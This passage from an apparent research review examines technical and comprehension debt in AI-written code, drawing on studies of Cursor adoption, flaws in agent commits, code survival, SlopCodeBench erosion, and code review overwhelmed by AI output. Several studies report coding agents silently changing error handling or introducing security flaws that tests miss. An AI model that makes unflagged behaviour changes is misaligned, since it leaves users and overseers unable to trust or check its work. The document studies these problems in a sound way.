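He and colleagues then estimated how complexity affects later speed. In their model, the number of lines a project adds in the following month is proportional to its complexity raised to the power −0.718, if everything else stays the same. Doubling complexity therefore reduces the number of added lines by 39%, since 2^−0.718 is 0.61. They report a fall of 64.5%, apparently because they calculated 2^0.718, which is 1.645, and treated the extra 0.645 as a decrease.

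The effect on the Cursor projects was smaller because their complexity didn't double. A 42% rise in complexity implies about 22% fewer added lines, and a 9% rise implies about 6% fewer. He et al. calculate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's initial boost.

Technical debt therefore explains only part of the slowdown. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings, which supports this explanation. Lines added are also a crude measure of speed, since a project can progress by deleting code.

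These results come from mostly small projects that adopted Cursor early, between January 2024 and March 2025. The typical project had three contributors. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect of Cursor smaller than the effect of using AI at all.

### Which flaws AI adds and removes

He and colleagues could see when a project adopted AI, but not which changes AI had made. Liu and colleagues examined 302,600 commits that carried an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as an agent's email address, in 6,299 public projects. They ran code-checking programs on the files before and after each commit, and counted a flaw as introduced if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed.

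The study found that the commits introduced 484,366 flaws. About 89% were code smells, 6% were errors that could make a program fail, and almost 5% were security problems. More than 90% of the commits introduced no detectable flaw, and the rest introduced an average of 17 or 18 each.

AI also removed existing flaws. The commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, leaving the projects with slightly fewer overall. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

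Liu and colleagues argue that AI is good at simple, repetitive tidying but worse at problems that require understanding the whole program. This is plausible, but the pattern may also reflect what developers ask for. Developers can easily ask an agent to clear a list of style warnings, but fewer may think to ask it to look for security problems. The security count also includes risky patterns that attackers may not currently be able to exploit.

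Copilot tidied a test program for Intel's RealSense cameras by replacing a number with a named constant, but never defined the constant. The program would fail when it reached that line, and a maintainer didn't fix it for more than three weeks. In December 2024 the agent Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, so the program could wait forever if the server didn't reply. The flaw remained in the latest version that Liu and colleagues checked.

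Overall, 22.7% of the tracked flaws were still present. The share was 22.8% for flaws more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers fixed flaws at a steady pace, fewer of the older ones would remain, so they seem to fix a flaw fairly soon or leave it alone.

But the age groups come from different tools and projects, so they don't show what happened to a single set of flaws over time. In a hand-checked sample, about 14% of the reported flaws were false alarms, and the researchers' program was right about 85% of the time when judging whether a flaw had survived. It also counted a flaw as resolved if someone had deleted the whole file.

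The bigger limitation is that Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones. They chose not to because many developers use AI without leaving any trace, so a set of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. As a result, their study can't show whether people would have introduced more flaws or fixed them sooner. Earlier research they cite found that code smells also linger in code written by people.

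### Whether human code lasts longer

Rahman and colleagues compared code from AI agents with code from people by following 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 public projects until the end of 2025. About half of the pull requests came from agents and half from people. The comparison is imperfect because, in an audited sample of agent pull requests, agents had made all the substantive changes in only two-thirds.

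With every pull request weighted equally, 34.5% of human-written lines had been changed or deleted by the end of the study. The figure was 24.1% for agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and 38.0% for Devin, which works more independently. Within the same projects, lines from the supervised agents were 24% less likely than human lines to be changed at any given time, while Devin's lines were about as likely as human lines to be changed.

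The result depends on whether the researchers give equal weight to each line or to each pull request. They illustrate this with an imaginary project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody ever changes. People have changed 91% of the code if each line counts equally, but 1% if each pull request does. In the real data, Devin's figure falls from 38.0% to 23.6% when each line counts equally, because one pull request contributed more than 40% of Devin's lines. The differences between agents and people were no longer statistically significant when counted this way.

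The same researchers returned to this problem in November 2026 with *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). They analysed the same merged code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves and whether to count generated files. Almost none of the analyses showed people changing the supervised agents' code sooner than human-written code.

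When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that people changed Devin's code sooner. But a single commit often changes many lines at once, so the lines aren't independent. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses found this effect, no more than they would expect by chance.

Researchers disagree about why people change AI-written code. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study of 182 projects by Xia and Miller, with data up to May 2026, found that people changed agents' code at about the same rate as human code, but more often to correct a defect. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that design on their own data, whether defect corrections were more common in agents' code depended on how they sorted changes by purpose. Their original study found a small difference, with bug fixes making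 up 35.6% of changes to agents' code and 32.5% of changes to human code.

On this evidence, AI-written code is not disposable, and it probably isn't much worse than human code line for line. Technical debt can still grow quickly because there is so much more code. A team that merges three times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, has to fix flaws three times as fast to keep up. Complexity and duplication may add to the debt, though the evidence on duplication comes mostly from GitClear.

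None of these studies follows code from the models released in late 2026. Liu and colleagues' search ended in March 2026, and Rahman and colleagues studied agents from 2025. The newer models may introduce fewer flaws per line, but they also let people produce more code.

### What project records can't show

None of these measures shows whether anyone understands the code. When code is rewritten often, its developers might understand it well enough to keep improving it, or they might keep guessing wrong. Code that nobody changes might be sound, or developers might be afraid to touch it, which Storey lists as a symptom of lost understanding. The long survival of agents' code suggests that less work is wasted, but it provides little evidence about comprehension debt.

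The refund program with the unexplained 90-day limit would do well on every measure in this section because it contains no duplicated code, it sets off no warnings, and nobody has rewritten it. The missing explanation will become a problem only when someone has to change the limit. Experiments in which people try to change unfamiliar code test for this problem much more directly.

Some software teams try to measure how well their developers understand the code, usually by looking at who wrote it. The *truck factor* is the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Programs estimate it from Git records, on the assumption that people understand the code they wrote. A study of 133 popular projects found that about two-thirds had a truck factor of one or two.

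Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI has made such measures meaningless. If an agent writes a file and a developer merges it, Git may list the developer as an author however much of it they studied. A project could appear to have six people who know the code when nobody does. Wheeler adds that giving more weight to long reviews or subtracting the agent's lines won't solve this, because Git doesn't record what a person understood.

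A commit is now much weaker evidence of understanding, as Wheeler says, but calling it "meaningless" goes too far. Oertel and colleagues' experiment showed that people who write code with a chatbot still learn something about it. A developer who has worked with an agent on a file for a month probably knows more about it than a colleague who has never opened it. The old measures are most misleading when agents merge code that nobody reads.

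A better measure would have to test people. Wheeler suggests asking whether developers can predict how a program will handle a new input, find where a change belongs, and explain the reasons for a design. Researchers already use questions like these in experiments on small programs, but Wheeler knows of no tool that continuously tests a whole team this way on a large system. Wheeler predicts that teams with a high truck factor but poor results on such tests will struggle to resolve incidents. To check this, a company could test its developers and then record how long they take to fix the next few serious failures.

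## Whether people and AI agents can still change the code later

Technical debt matters only if it makes later changes slower or more likely to go wrong. Churn and complexity scores are only indirect signs of this. Researchers have now tested it directly by giving people and AI agents code and a change to make.

### Human developers extending AI-assisted code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran a two-phase experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers (*Echoes of AI*, 2025). Everyone worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, 76 people extended its search function to take account of time, about half of them with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search again to cover cost. Nobody in the second phase was allowed to use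 AI.

The median time for the second change was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. People's times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with the change taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more on AI-assisted code. The finished programs scored about the same on a measure of code quality, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

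The experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. In a second analysis, which focused on code from habitual AI users, the estimated effect ranged from 46% faster to 33% slower. So AI assistance probably didn't make the code drastically harder to change, but a moderate slowdown is possible.

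A difference might have appeared after one more round of changes. People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people who extended code written without AI. But the second group more often added a different flaw, passing many separate numbers and pieces of text between functions.

Markus Borg works for CodeScene, which sells code-quality tools and owns the quality score used in the experiment. This is a conflict of interest, but CodeScene would probably gain more from a finding that AI damages code.

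The result is weak evidence about AI-built artifacts today for two bigger reasons. First, the experiment took place between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common, and nobody handed the whole first task to an agent. Second, everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the experiment tested the code itself and not what its author had learned from writing it. In a company, the person who wrote a feature often extends it or can at least answer questions about it. Oertel and colleagues found that people know code they wrote themselves better than code they wrote with a chatbot, but Borg and colleagues' experiment did not measure that advantage.

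An experiment like this with agent-written code would be useful, because people still seem to do most of the maintenance. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 89% of later changes to code from supervised agents, and 86% of changes to Devin's code. People's true shares are probably lower, since some AI use doesn't appear in project records.

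### Agents building on agents' code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, considered testing people on agent-written code but decided that recruiting enough developers was infeasible. They tested agents instead, using 1,377 tasks from real software projects. Each comparison had three steps:

1. The researchers deleted the contents of some functions in a project, leaving only the functions' names and inputs.
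2. An agent filled the functions in again. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests.
3. An agent using the same model then attempted a further change, such as fixing a bug, once on the agent's version and once on the original human version.

The third step used the same task and tests for both versions, so any consistent difference should come from who wrote the earlier code. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the share of tasks that GLM 4.7 completed fell from 45% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 46% to 39% on the same tasks, while GPT-5 did slightly better on the agent's code. The average loss was about 8 percentage points for refactoring and 4 for bug fixes.

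Those losses are modest, and agent-written code sometimes helped. In more than a third of the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on the agent's version.

The usual measures of code quality, complexity and length, didn't predict which version of the earlier code would cause trouble. The clearest warning sign was a change in how the code handled errors or bad input. Suppose a human-written function stops with an error message when a setting is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Both pass the existing tests if none covers a missing setting. A later change that relies on the error message then works with the human's version but fails with the agent's. This resembles the error-hiding code that Liu and colleagues and GitClear found in project records. But an AI judge traced only a fifth of the failures it examined to differences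 in handling errors or bad input.

The experiment may exaggerate the gap. The tests for the later change came from the original project, so they were designed around the human code. An agent's version could fail them for being different, even if it was just as sensible. In a real project, developers would write later tests for whatever code they had. The experiment could also understate the gap, because Patel and colleagues followed only one further change, and small differences could add up over many.

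### What happens after many changes

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) followed agents for longer in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark of 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the code it wrote earlier. It has no memory of its previous work except the code, and it never sees the tests.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching through source code. The first version only has to handle Python. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add more powerful searches and automatic corrections, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote the first version with only Python in mind will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the last, while one that left room for other languages can just add them.

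To measure how the code's structure changes, Orlanski and colleagues use a quantity they call *structural erosion*. It starts from each function's *cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the function has to choose between paths. They then give the function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have three functions:

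| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| Read settings | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Print results | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only the search function is above the threshold, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.80. A high score means most of the difficult logic is in a few large functions, where each new change risks breaking something else.

The threshold makes the score somewhat crude. If a programmer splits the search function into two functions with a complexity of 8 each, erosion drops from 0.80 to zero, although the program still makes much the same decisions. Erosion therefore measures how concentrated the complexity is rather than the total amount.

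A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from about four to 24.

In one problem, for example, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function had to recognise seven options that a user could type, and the model wrote nearly the same pair of checks for each one. A programmer would normally write the checks once and reuse them.

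Code written by people gets worse too, but less often. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects in the same way and found that erosion had risen in 53% of them. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. Hobby projects with few followers averaged 0.33, so the difference isn't because the human projects were all large and carefully managed.

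They also report that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code as in the human projects, but this comparison is less reliable because the steps aren't the same size. An agent's step is one checkpoint with a new set of requirements. For the human projects, they sampled up to 30 commits from histories that could cover years.

### Asking for better code

The agents in the main experiment had no instructions to keep their code tidy, but Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. This prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT-5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28, both below the human average. So agents can structure code much better than they do by default.

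But the prompt mostly improved the initial code, which usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. GPT-5.4 was the exception, ending with better code than it started with. The share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5's program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. A second prompt, which told agents to write a plan first, had similar but weaker effects on quality. On average, the two prompts raised costs by 12%.

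Neither prompt gave the agents a separate step for reorganising their code. A software team can stop adding features for a week to tidy up, and it could tell an agent to do the same. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when agents keep adding features without such a break, and a careful team could get better results from them.

Newer models have improved in some ways. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but not yet GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.3% of checkpoints, the highest share on the leaderboard and slightly above GPT-5.5's 14.8%. These scores overstate how broken the programs are, because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the tests of the main requirements at 74% of checkpoints.

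Most of the newest models write less repetitive code than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was as low as 0.16, below the human average of 0.19. But the newest models' erosion scores range from 0.47 to 0.79, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard gives only averages for whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' code still gets worse with each checkpoint.

A model's effort setting seems to matter as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at very high effort, but very high effort cost four times as much per checkpoint. It also passed slightly fewer checkpoints in full, so a company that judged only by whether the program worked would have no reason to pay for it.

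### How much untidy code slows agents down

Erosion matters to agents only if it makes their later work harder. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this with six pairs of codebases. The two codebases in each pair did the same thing, but one was much tidier. Agents created three of the pairs by adding unused code to clean codebases and merging small functions into large ones, and the other three by cleaning up messy code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks, ten times on each version.

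The AI agent passed 91.3% of the tests on the tidy code and 92.1% on the messy code, so tidiness made no real difference to its success rate. On the tidy code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. It also went back 34% less often to files it had already edited, perhaps because it was more confident in its earlier changes.

Even the saving in tokens was unreliable. When the agent repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the attempt that used the most tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the attempt that used the fewest. On 11 of the 27 main tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on the messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for keeping code tidy, so a clearer benefit from tidy code would have suited their employer better.

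The tasks may have been too easy to reveal much harm, since the agent passed more than nine in ten tests either way. But Patel and colleagues found that complexity didn't predict where agents would fail. Together, the two experiments suggest that agents handle ugly code fairly well and struggle more with code that behaves unexpectedly. If so, the rising erosion in SlopCodeBench is a bigger problem for people than for agents. He and colleagues call the extra complexity in AI-written code a "comprehension tax" and point out that readability will matter as long as people review code.

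### Whether better models can repair the damage

The best argument against worrying about technical debt in AI-written code is probably that a better model could clean up the code next year. There is some evidence for this.

The *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), from the media and software company Every, is based on the company's document editor, Proof, which kept crashing and duplicating documents. The opening prompt described Proof's code as "vibecoded slop", meaning that someone had built it by telling an AI system what they wanted without reading the result closely. When several people edited a document at once, the live document, the database and various repair processes could all change which version counted as correct. The task was to redesign the system around one authoritative version and delete the rest.

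Two senior engineers who did the redesign scored 89 and 96 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Fable 5 scored 91. The biggest difference was in simplification, where Opus 4.7 got 2 points out of 25 because it left most of the old machinery in place, while Fable 5 got 24.

The exact ranking is unreliable because Every tested only one codebase, counted one run per model, and gave different models different follow-up instructions. But a single success shows that an AI model can sometimes rescue a badly built system about as well as a senior engineer can.

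The agents' files included information about an earlier outage, a kind of record that many AI-built artifacts lack. The scoring rewarded agents for keeping the protections that past failures had led to. Models often identified the right design early but then lost points by dropping some of these protections. A strange-looking line of code may be the only thing preventing a repeat of an earlier crash. If nobody wrote down why it is there (Storey's intent debt), even a better model may delete it as clutter.

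Agents can also do more routine cleaning. To create their three cleaned-up codebases, Trivedi and Schmitt had agents work through lists of warnings from a code-checking program. The agents removed between 72% and 88% of the warnings, and the tests still passed. But complexity relative to the amount of code fell by only 5% to 9%. The agents split up some huge functions, which mostly spread the complexity over more functions. They also declined to change a few of the largest structures.

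The cleaning did help in one codebase, where the agents replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that passed the work to about ten clearly named helpers each. On a later task in that part of the code, an agent used 35% fewer tokens because it could find the right place to edit. In another codebase, the agents added helpers but kept the original logic, and an agent used 8% more tokens on a later task.

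Using AI to clean up code is also riskier when the code most needs it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites newer research by Borg and others, who found that AI breaks code less often when reorganising code already in good condition.

Models are still much worse at writing well-designed code than code that works. In July 2026, Ehrenberg (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 15.9% in a way that also met its standards for design. Fable 5 solved fewer tasks (46.5%) but met the design standards on more (29.1%). By the end of that month, according to Snorkel AI (2026), Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied for first place with 33 well-designed solutions each. They succeeded on different tasks, so at least one of the three produced a well-designed solution on 55 tasks.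 Having several models attempt a repair and choosing the best result might therefore work better than relying on one, if someone can tell which result is best.

In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and Lazzari (2026) suspect that AI's productivity gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature codebases. This would help explain why developers completed 26% more tasks with AI in a large field experiment but were slower with it in METR's first trial, which used established projects. If they are right, AI-built systems will become harder to change as they age, even with AI's help. But the slowdown METR measured has probably ended, and Fable 5's repair of Proof suggests that models are improving quickly at this kind of work.

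Better models will probably be able to fix much of the technical debt that earlier models leave behind, at least where a system has good tests and someone has recorded what it is for.

### Maintainable by AI, but hard for people to oversee

Comprehension debt is different, because an agent can repair a program without any person learning how it works. For example, if a regulator ordered a change to the refund program's 90-day limit, a good agent could probably change the limit everywhere it is used and update the tests within minutes. The program would be very well maintained, even if no person understood it.

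The shop's owner would still have to decide whether to change the limit for every product or only some, and would need a way to check the agent's work without relying on tests that agent had updated.

AI maintenance can also make oversight easier. A version of Proof with one authoritative document is simpler to explain than one in which several processes compete to change it. An engineer who never understood the old system might understand the new one. But someone has to take the time to learn it, and each large rewrite makes some of what people knew about the previous version obsolete. If a company has every new model rebuild its software, fewer people could be able to explain the code each year, even as it gets cleaner.

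Unintended changes in behaviour are a particular risk when only agents maintain a program. If no test covers a change, only someone who knows what the code is supposed to do will notice it, and the next agent may treat the new behaviour as intended. In the failures that Patel and colleagues examined, such changes remained unaltered after the agent's next edit 86% of the time.

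## Review, and how fast unread code accumulates

Code review is a team's main chance to notice an unintended change before merging it. A colleague who reads a change also learns how that part of the program works and can explain it later if its author leaves.

The inspection experiments showed that reviewers miss many faults, but review still helps. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite research in which more participation in reviews was associated with fewer defects after release. In another study they cite, reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change.

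Most code reviews were short even before AI, but reviewers could keep up because people wrote code slowly. A programmer might spend a day on 100 lines that a colleague could read in 20 minutes. Even if the colleague only skimmed them, the programmer understood the code. When an agent writes the code, the review may be the only time anyone learns how it works.

### A company that doubled its output

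The most detailed record of review under pressure comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests up to April 2026. Hao He also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

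The engineers reached the target after ten months. By then, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Multiplying the shares in the table by the growth in volume suggests that the total number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled.

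Careful reviews didn't get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge, and in 2026 they took at least 73. The company kept up by putting a smaller share of its changes through this kind of review.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, although He and colleagues point out that this measure misses outages and code that has become harder to maintain. Silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say.

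According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. Its customers said many of their own pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Meta has gone further for changes it considers low-risk. An automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 of them, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

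### What an AI reviewer can replace

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that mandatory human review is already redundant, because agents can find defects, enforce style, transfer knowledge and keep a team aware of changes more cheaply than people can. The claim about defects is plausible, at least for routine changes. AI reviewers are also quicker. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) found that they typically responded within five minutes. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), people took a median of 12.6 hours to start reviewing Claude Code's pull requests, the longest wait for any of the five agents studied.

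The claim about knowledge is weaker, because even when an agent explains a change clearly, the team learns nothing until somebody reads the explanation. Existing AI reviewers also rarely write comments that teach. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that over 95% of their comments were about defects or possible improvements, whereas human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code and shared what they knew.

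An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code if the same company made both. Selvanayagam found that an AI product other than the one that wrote the code had reviewed only about 1.6% of agents' pull requests.

### How people review agents' code in public projects

Results from public projects are less consistent. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, looked at merged pull requests that people had made with an agent and submitted under their own names. Nobody else had commented on or reviewed 79% of them, compared with 19.8% of human-written pull requests in the same projects. But when an agent submitted the work from its own account, fewer than 2% of merged pull requests had no human response.

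People may review code more carefully when it obviously comes from a machine. The person who submitted the agent's work may also have already read it, in which case at least one human understood the change. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of these changes were easy, but they didn't check.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests and found no visible human involvement in 84% of them. But in projects where they could compare agents' pull requests with human ones, people took part in about 30% of both. They counted silent approvals as no review, which probably explains much of the difference from Gao and colleagues' results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely to be reviewed than human ones, but that the gap was narrowing.

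In the projects that Duma and colleagues studied, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% of human comments on human-written code. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed agents' code at least ten times. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers with a growing backlog began to approve out of habit.

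Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and all the agents received updates during the study. The best evidence for habit is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. If better agents fully explained the trend, approval should have risen more over time. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which changes they could safely trust.

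Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects from 224 organisations, where the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. But their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on these pull requests, and to 36% on ones that showed AI use. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before and spread them over far more code. This fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where each reviewer seemed to have a fairly fixed amount of attention.

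### Teams that knowingly put off understanding

Some developers know they are falling behind on review. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, and a survey of 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up." At another organisation, code output had risen from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. At 300 lines an hour, reading all of that would take more than 300 people working full-time.

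These teams merge code they don't understand because it works and they are under pressure to deliver. One developer said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt they had to keep going. Another had found that when such code needs reorganising, "you have no way to begin".

Lyu and colleagues use *comprehension debt* only for understanding that a team knowingly postpones. This definition suits the metaphor, since borrowers usually know they have taken out a loan. But it excludes gaps in understanding that nobody has noticed, which are probably more dangerous because no one is planning to close them.

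One response is to let agents diagnose and repair code that people can't follow. Of the survey respondents who rated this approach, 54% considered it effective, the lowest score among the 12 practices. The interviewees mostly worked at large technology companies and were building agents themselves, so the study doesn't show how common deliberate postponement is elsewhere.

### A simple model of the understood share

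A small model with invented numbers illustrates how unread code could accumulate. Suppose that each week a company merges *g* lines of code, and its staff come to understand *c* lines and delete a fraction *d* of all the code. Each week the staff also lose their understanding of a fraction *f* of the code they understood, because people forget it or leave.

The total amount of code, *T*, grows by *g* lines a week and shrinks by *d* × *T*. It stops growing when these are equal, which happens when:

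*T* = *g* / *d*

The amount of understood code, *U*, grows by *c* lines a week. It shrinks by *d* × *U* through deletion and by *f* × *U* through forgetting and departures, so it levels off when:

*U* = *c* / (*d* + *f*)

Dividing the second result by the first gives the understood share in the long run:

*U* / *T* = (*c* / *g*) × *d* / (*d* + *f*)

The table uses *c* = 4,000 lines, *d* = 1% and *f* = 0.5%.

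| Lines merged per week (*g*) | Total code | Understood code | Understood share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400,000 | 267,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 267,000 | 27% |
| 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 267,000 | 13% |

In the first row, the staff understand every line they merge, but the share is only 67% because they later forget some of it. The second row could be the same company after it adopts AI. The staff understand as much code as before, but the share falls to 27% because there is so much more of it. If output doubles again and they still understand the same amount, the share halves.

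If output jumped from 4,000 to 10,000 lines a week, the share would fall gradually, from 67% to about 41% after one year and 34% after two. A company could therefore adopt AI, see no trouble for several months and wrongly conclude that its staff were keeping up.

The model assumes that all four rates stay constant, that *c* is no greater than *g*, and that people are equally likely to delete code they understand and code they don't. AI could raise or lower *c*. Good explanations might help people understand code faster, but the comprehension experiments suggest that they often learn less when they don't write it themselves.

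The model also gives every line equal weight, which is its biggest simplification. A shop needs someone who understands its refund rules far more than someone who understands the code that draws its logo. Understanding 27% of the code might be enough if that includes the most important parts, while even 67% might be too little if the refund rules are left out.

Data from the company He and colleagues studied allow a rough check on two of the rates, *g* and *c*. Monthly lines changed per developer rose from 5,246 to 12,505, while the typical reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before. If *g* grew by that much and *c* stayed flat, the understood share would eventually fall by more than half. But comments are a crude measure of understanding, and changed lines include deletions. There is no similar evidence for *d* or *f*.

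### When deleting code helps

Faros and GitClear treat churn as a possible warning sign, but in this formula higher churn can raise the share of code that people understand. If the company in the second row deletes 2% of its code each week instead of 1%, its understood share rises from 27% to 32%. People have had more time to forget old code, so deleting it faster leaves a codebase they remember better. The staff understand fewer lines (160,000 instead of 267,000), but the codebase is half the size.

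This works only if the company doesn't replace what it deletes. Suppose it needs all one million lines and has an agent write a new line for every one it removes. Deleting 2% a week then means merging 20,000 new lines a week, and the understood share drops to 16%. Removing unused features therefore raises the share, but having an agent rewrite features people need lowers it unless somebody studies the new version.

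### Inferring knowledge from authorship

A company can calculate *g* and *d* from its Git records, but those records don't show what anyone understands or has forgotten. The usual substitute is authorship, which is the basis of the truck factor. One well-known method credits each file to the people who contributed most to it, then removes the developers with the most files, one at a time, until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. A related measure, the *degree-of-knowledge* model, also counts how often a developer has worked with a piece of code in their editor.

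All these measures depend on the assumption that people understand the code they wrote, which is why Wheeler rejects them for AI-written code, however they are weighted. The assumption worked reasonably well while a person usually had to write code before it could enter the project, although developers could still paste in code they didn't understand or forget what they had written.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) collected data on how developers had added ChatGPT's code to GitHub projects, then simulated different levels of AI contribution. In most scenarios, a knowledge model and the truck factor based on it changed measurably. The measures are therefore sensitive to who gets credit for AI's code, but the simulation didn't test whether the people who merged the code understood it.

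### Whether the records still tell us anything

Weak evidence of understanding can still be useful. Suppose 70% of developers who spent an hour working through a file understand it, compared with 20% of those who approved it within a minute. Review time doesn't show for certain whether a particular developer understands the file, but a manager who needs someone to fix it should ask the first group.

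Two of the comprehension experiments suggest that records of how people work with AI contain signs of whether they understand the code. Qiao and colleagues found that students with better comprehension scores returned to newly written code more often, and Balepur and colleagues found higher scores among those who approved an agent's changes one file at a time. Careful checking may not have caused the better scores, but it could still help identify who understands the code.

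These were small studies of students who had just finished a task. Nobody knows whether the same signals would show what a professional team understands a year later. Wheeler acknowledges that, before AI, records of how developers interacted with code showed knowledge that authorship records missed.

Review records are probably a weaker signal. A careful reader may leave no comment, and a comment may only be an instruction to an agent. Staff who know that managers are counting comments could have AI write them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest searching transcripts of people's work with agents for signs that they questioned or inspected the output. They would use these signs only to decide where to look more closely, because neither steady nor falling numbers prove whether people understand the code.

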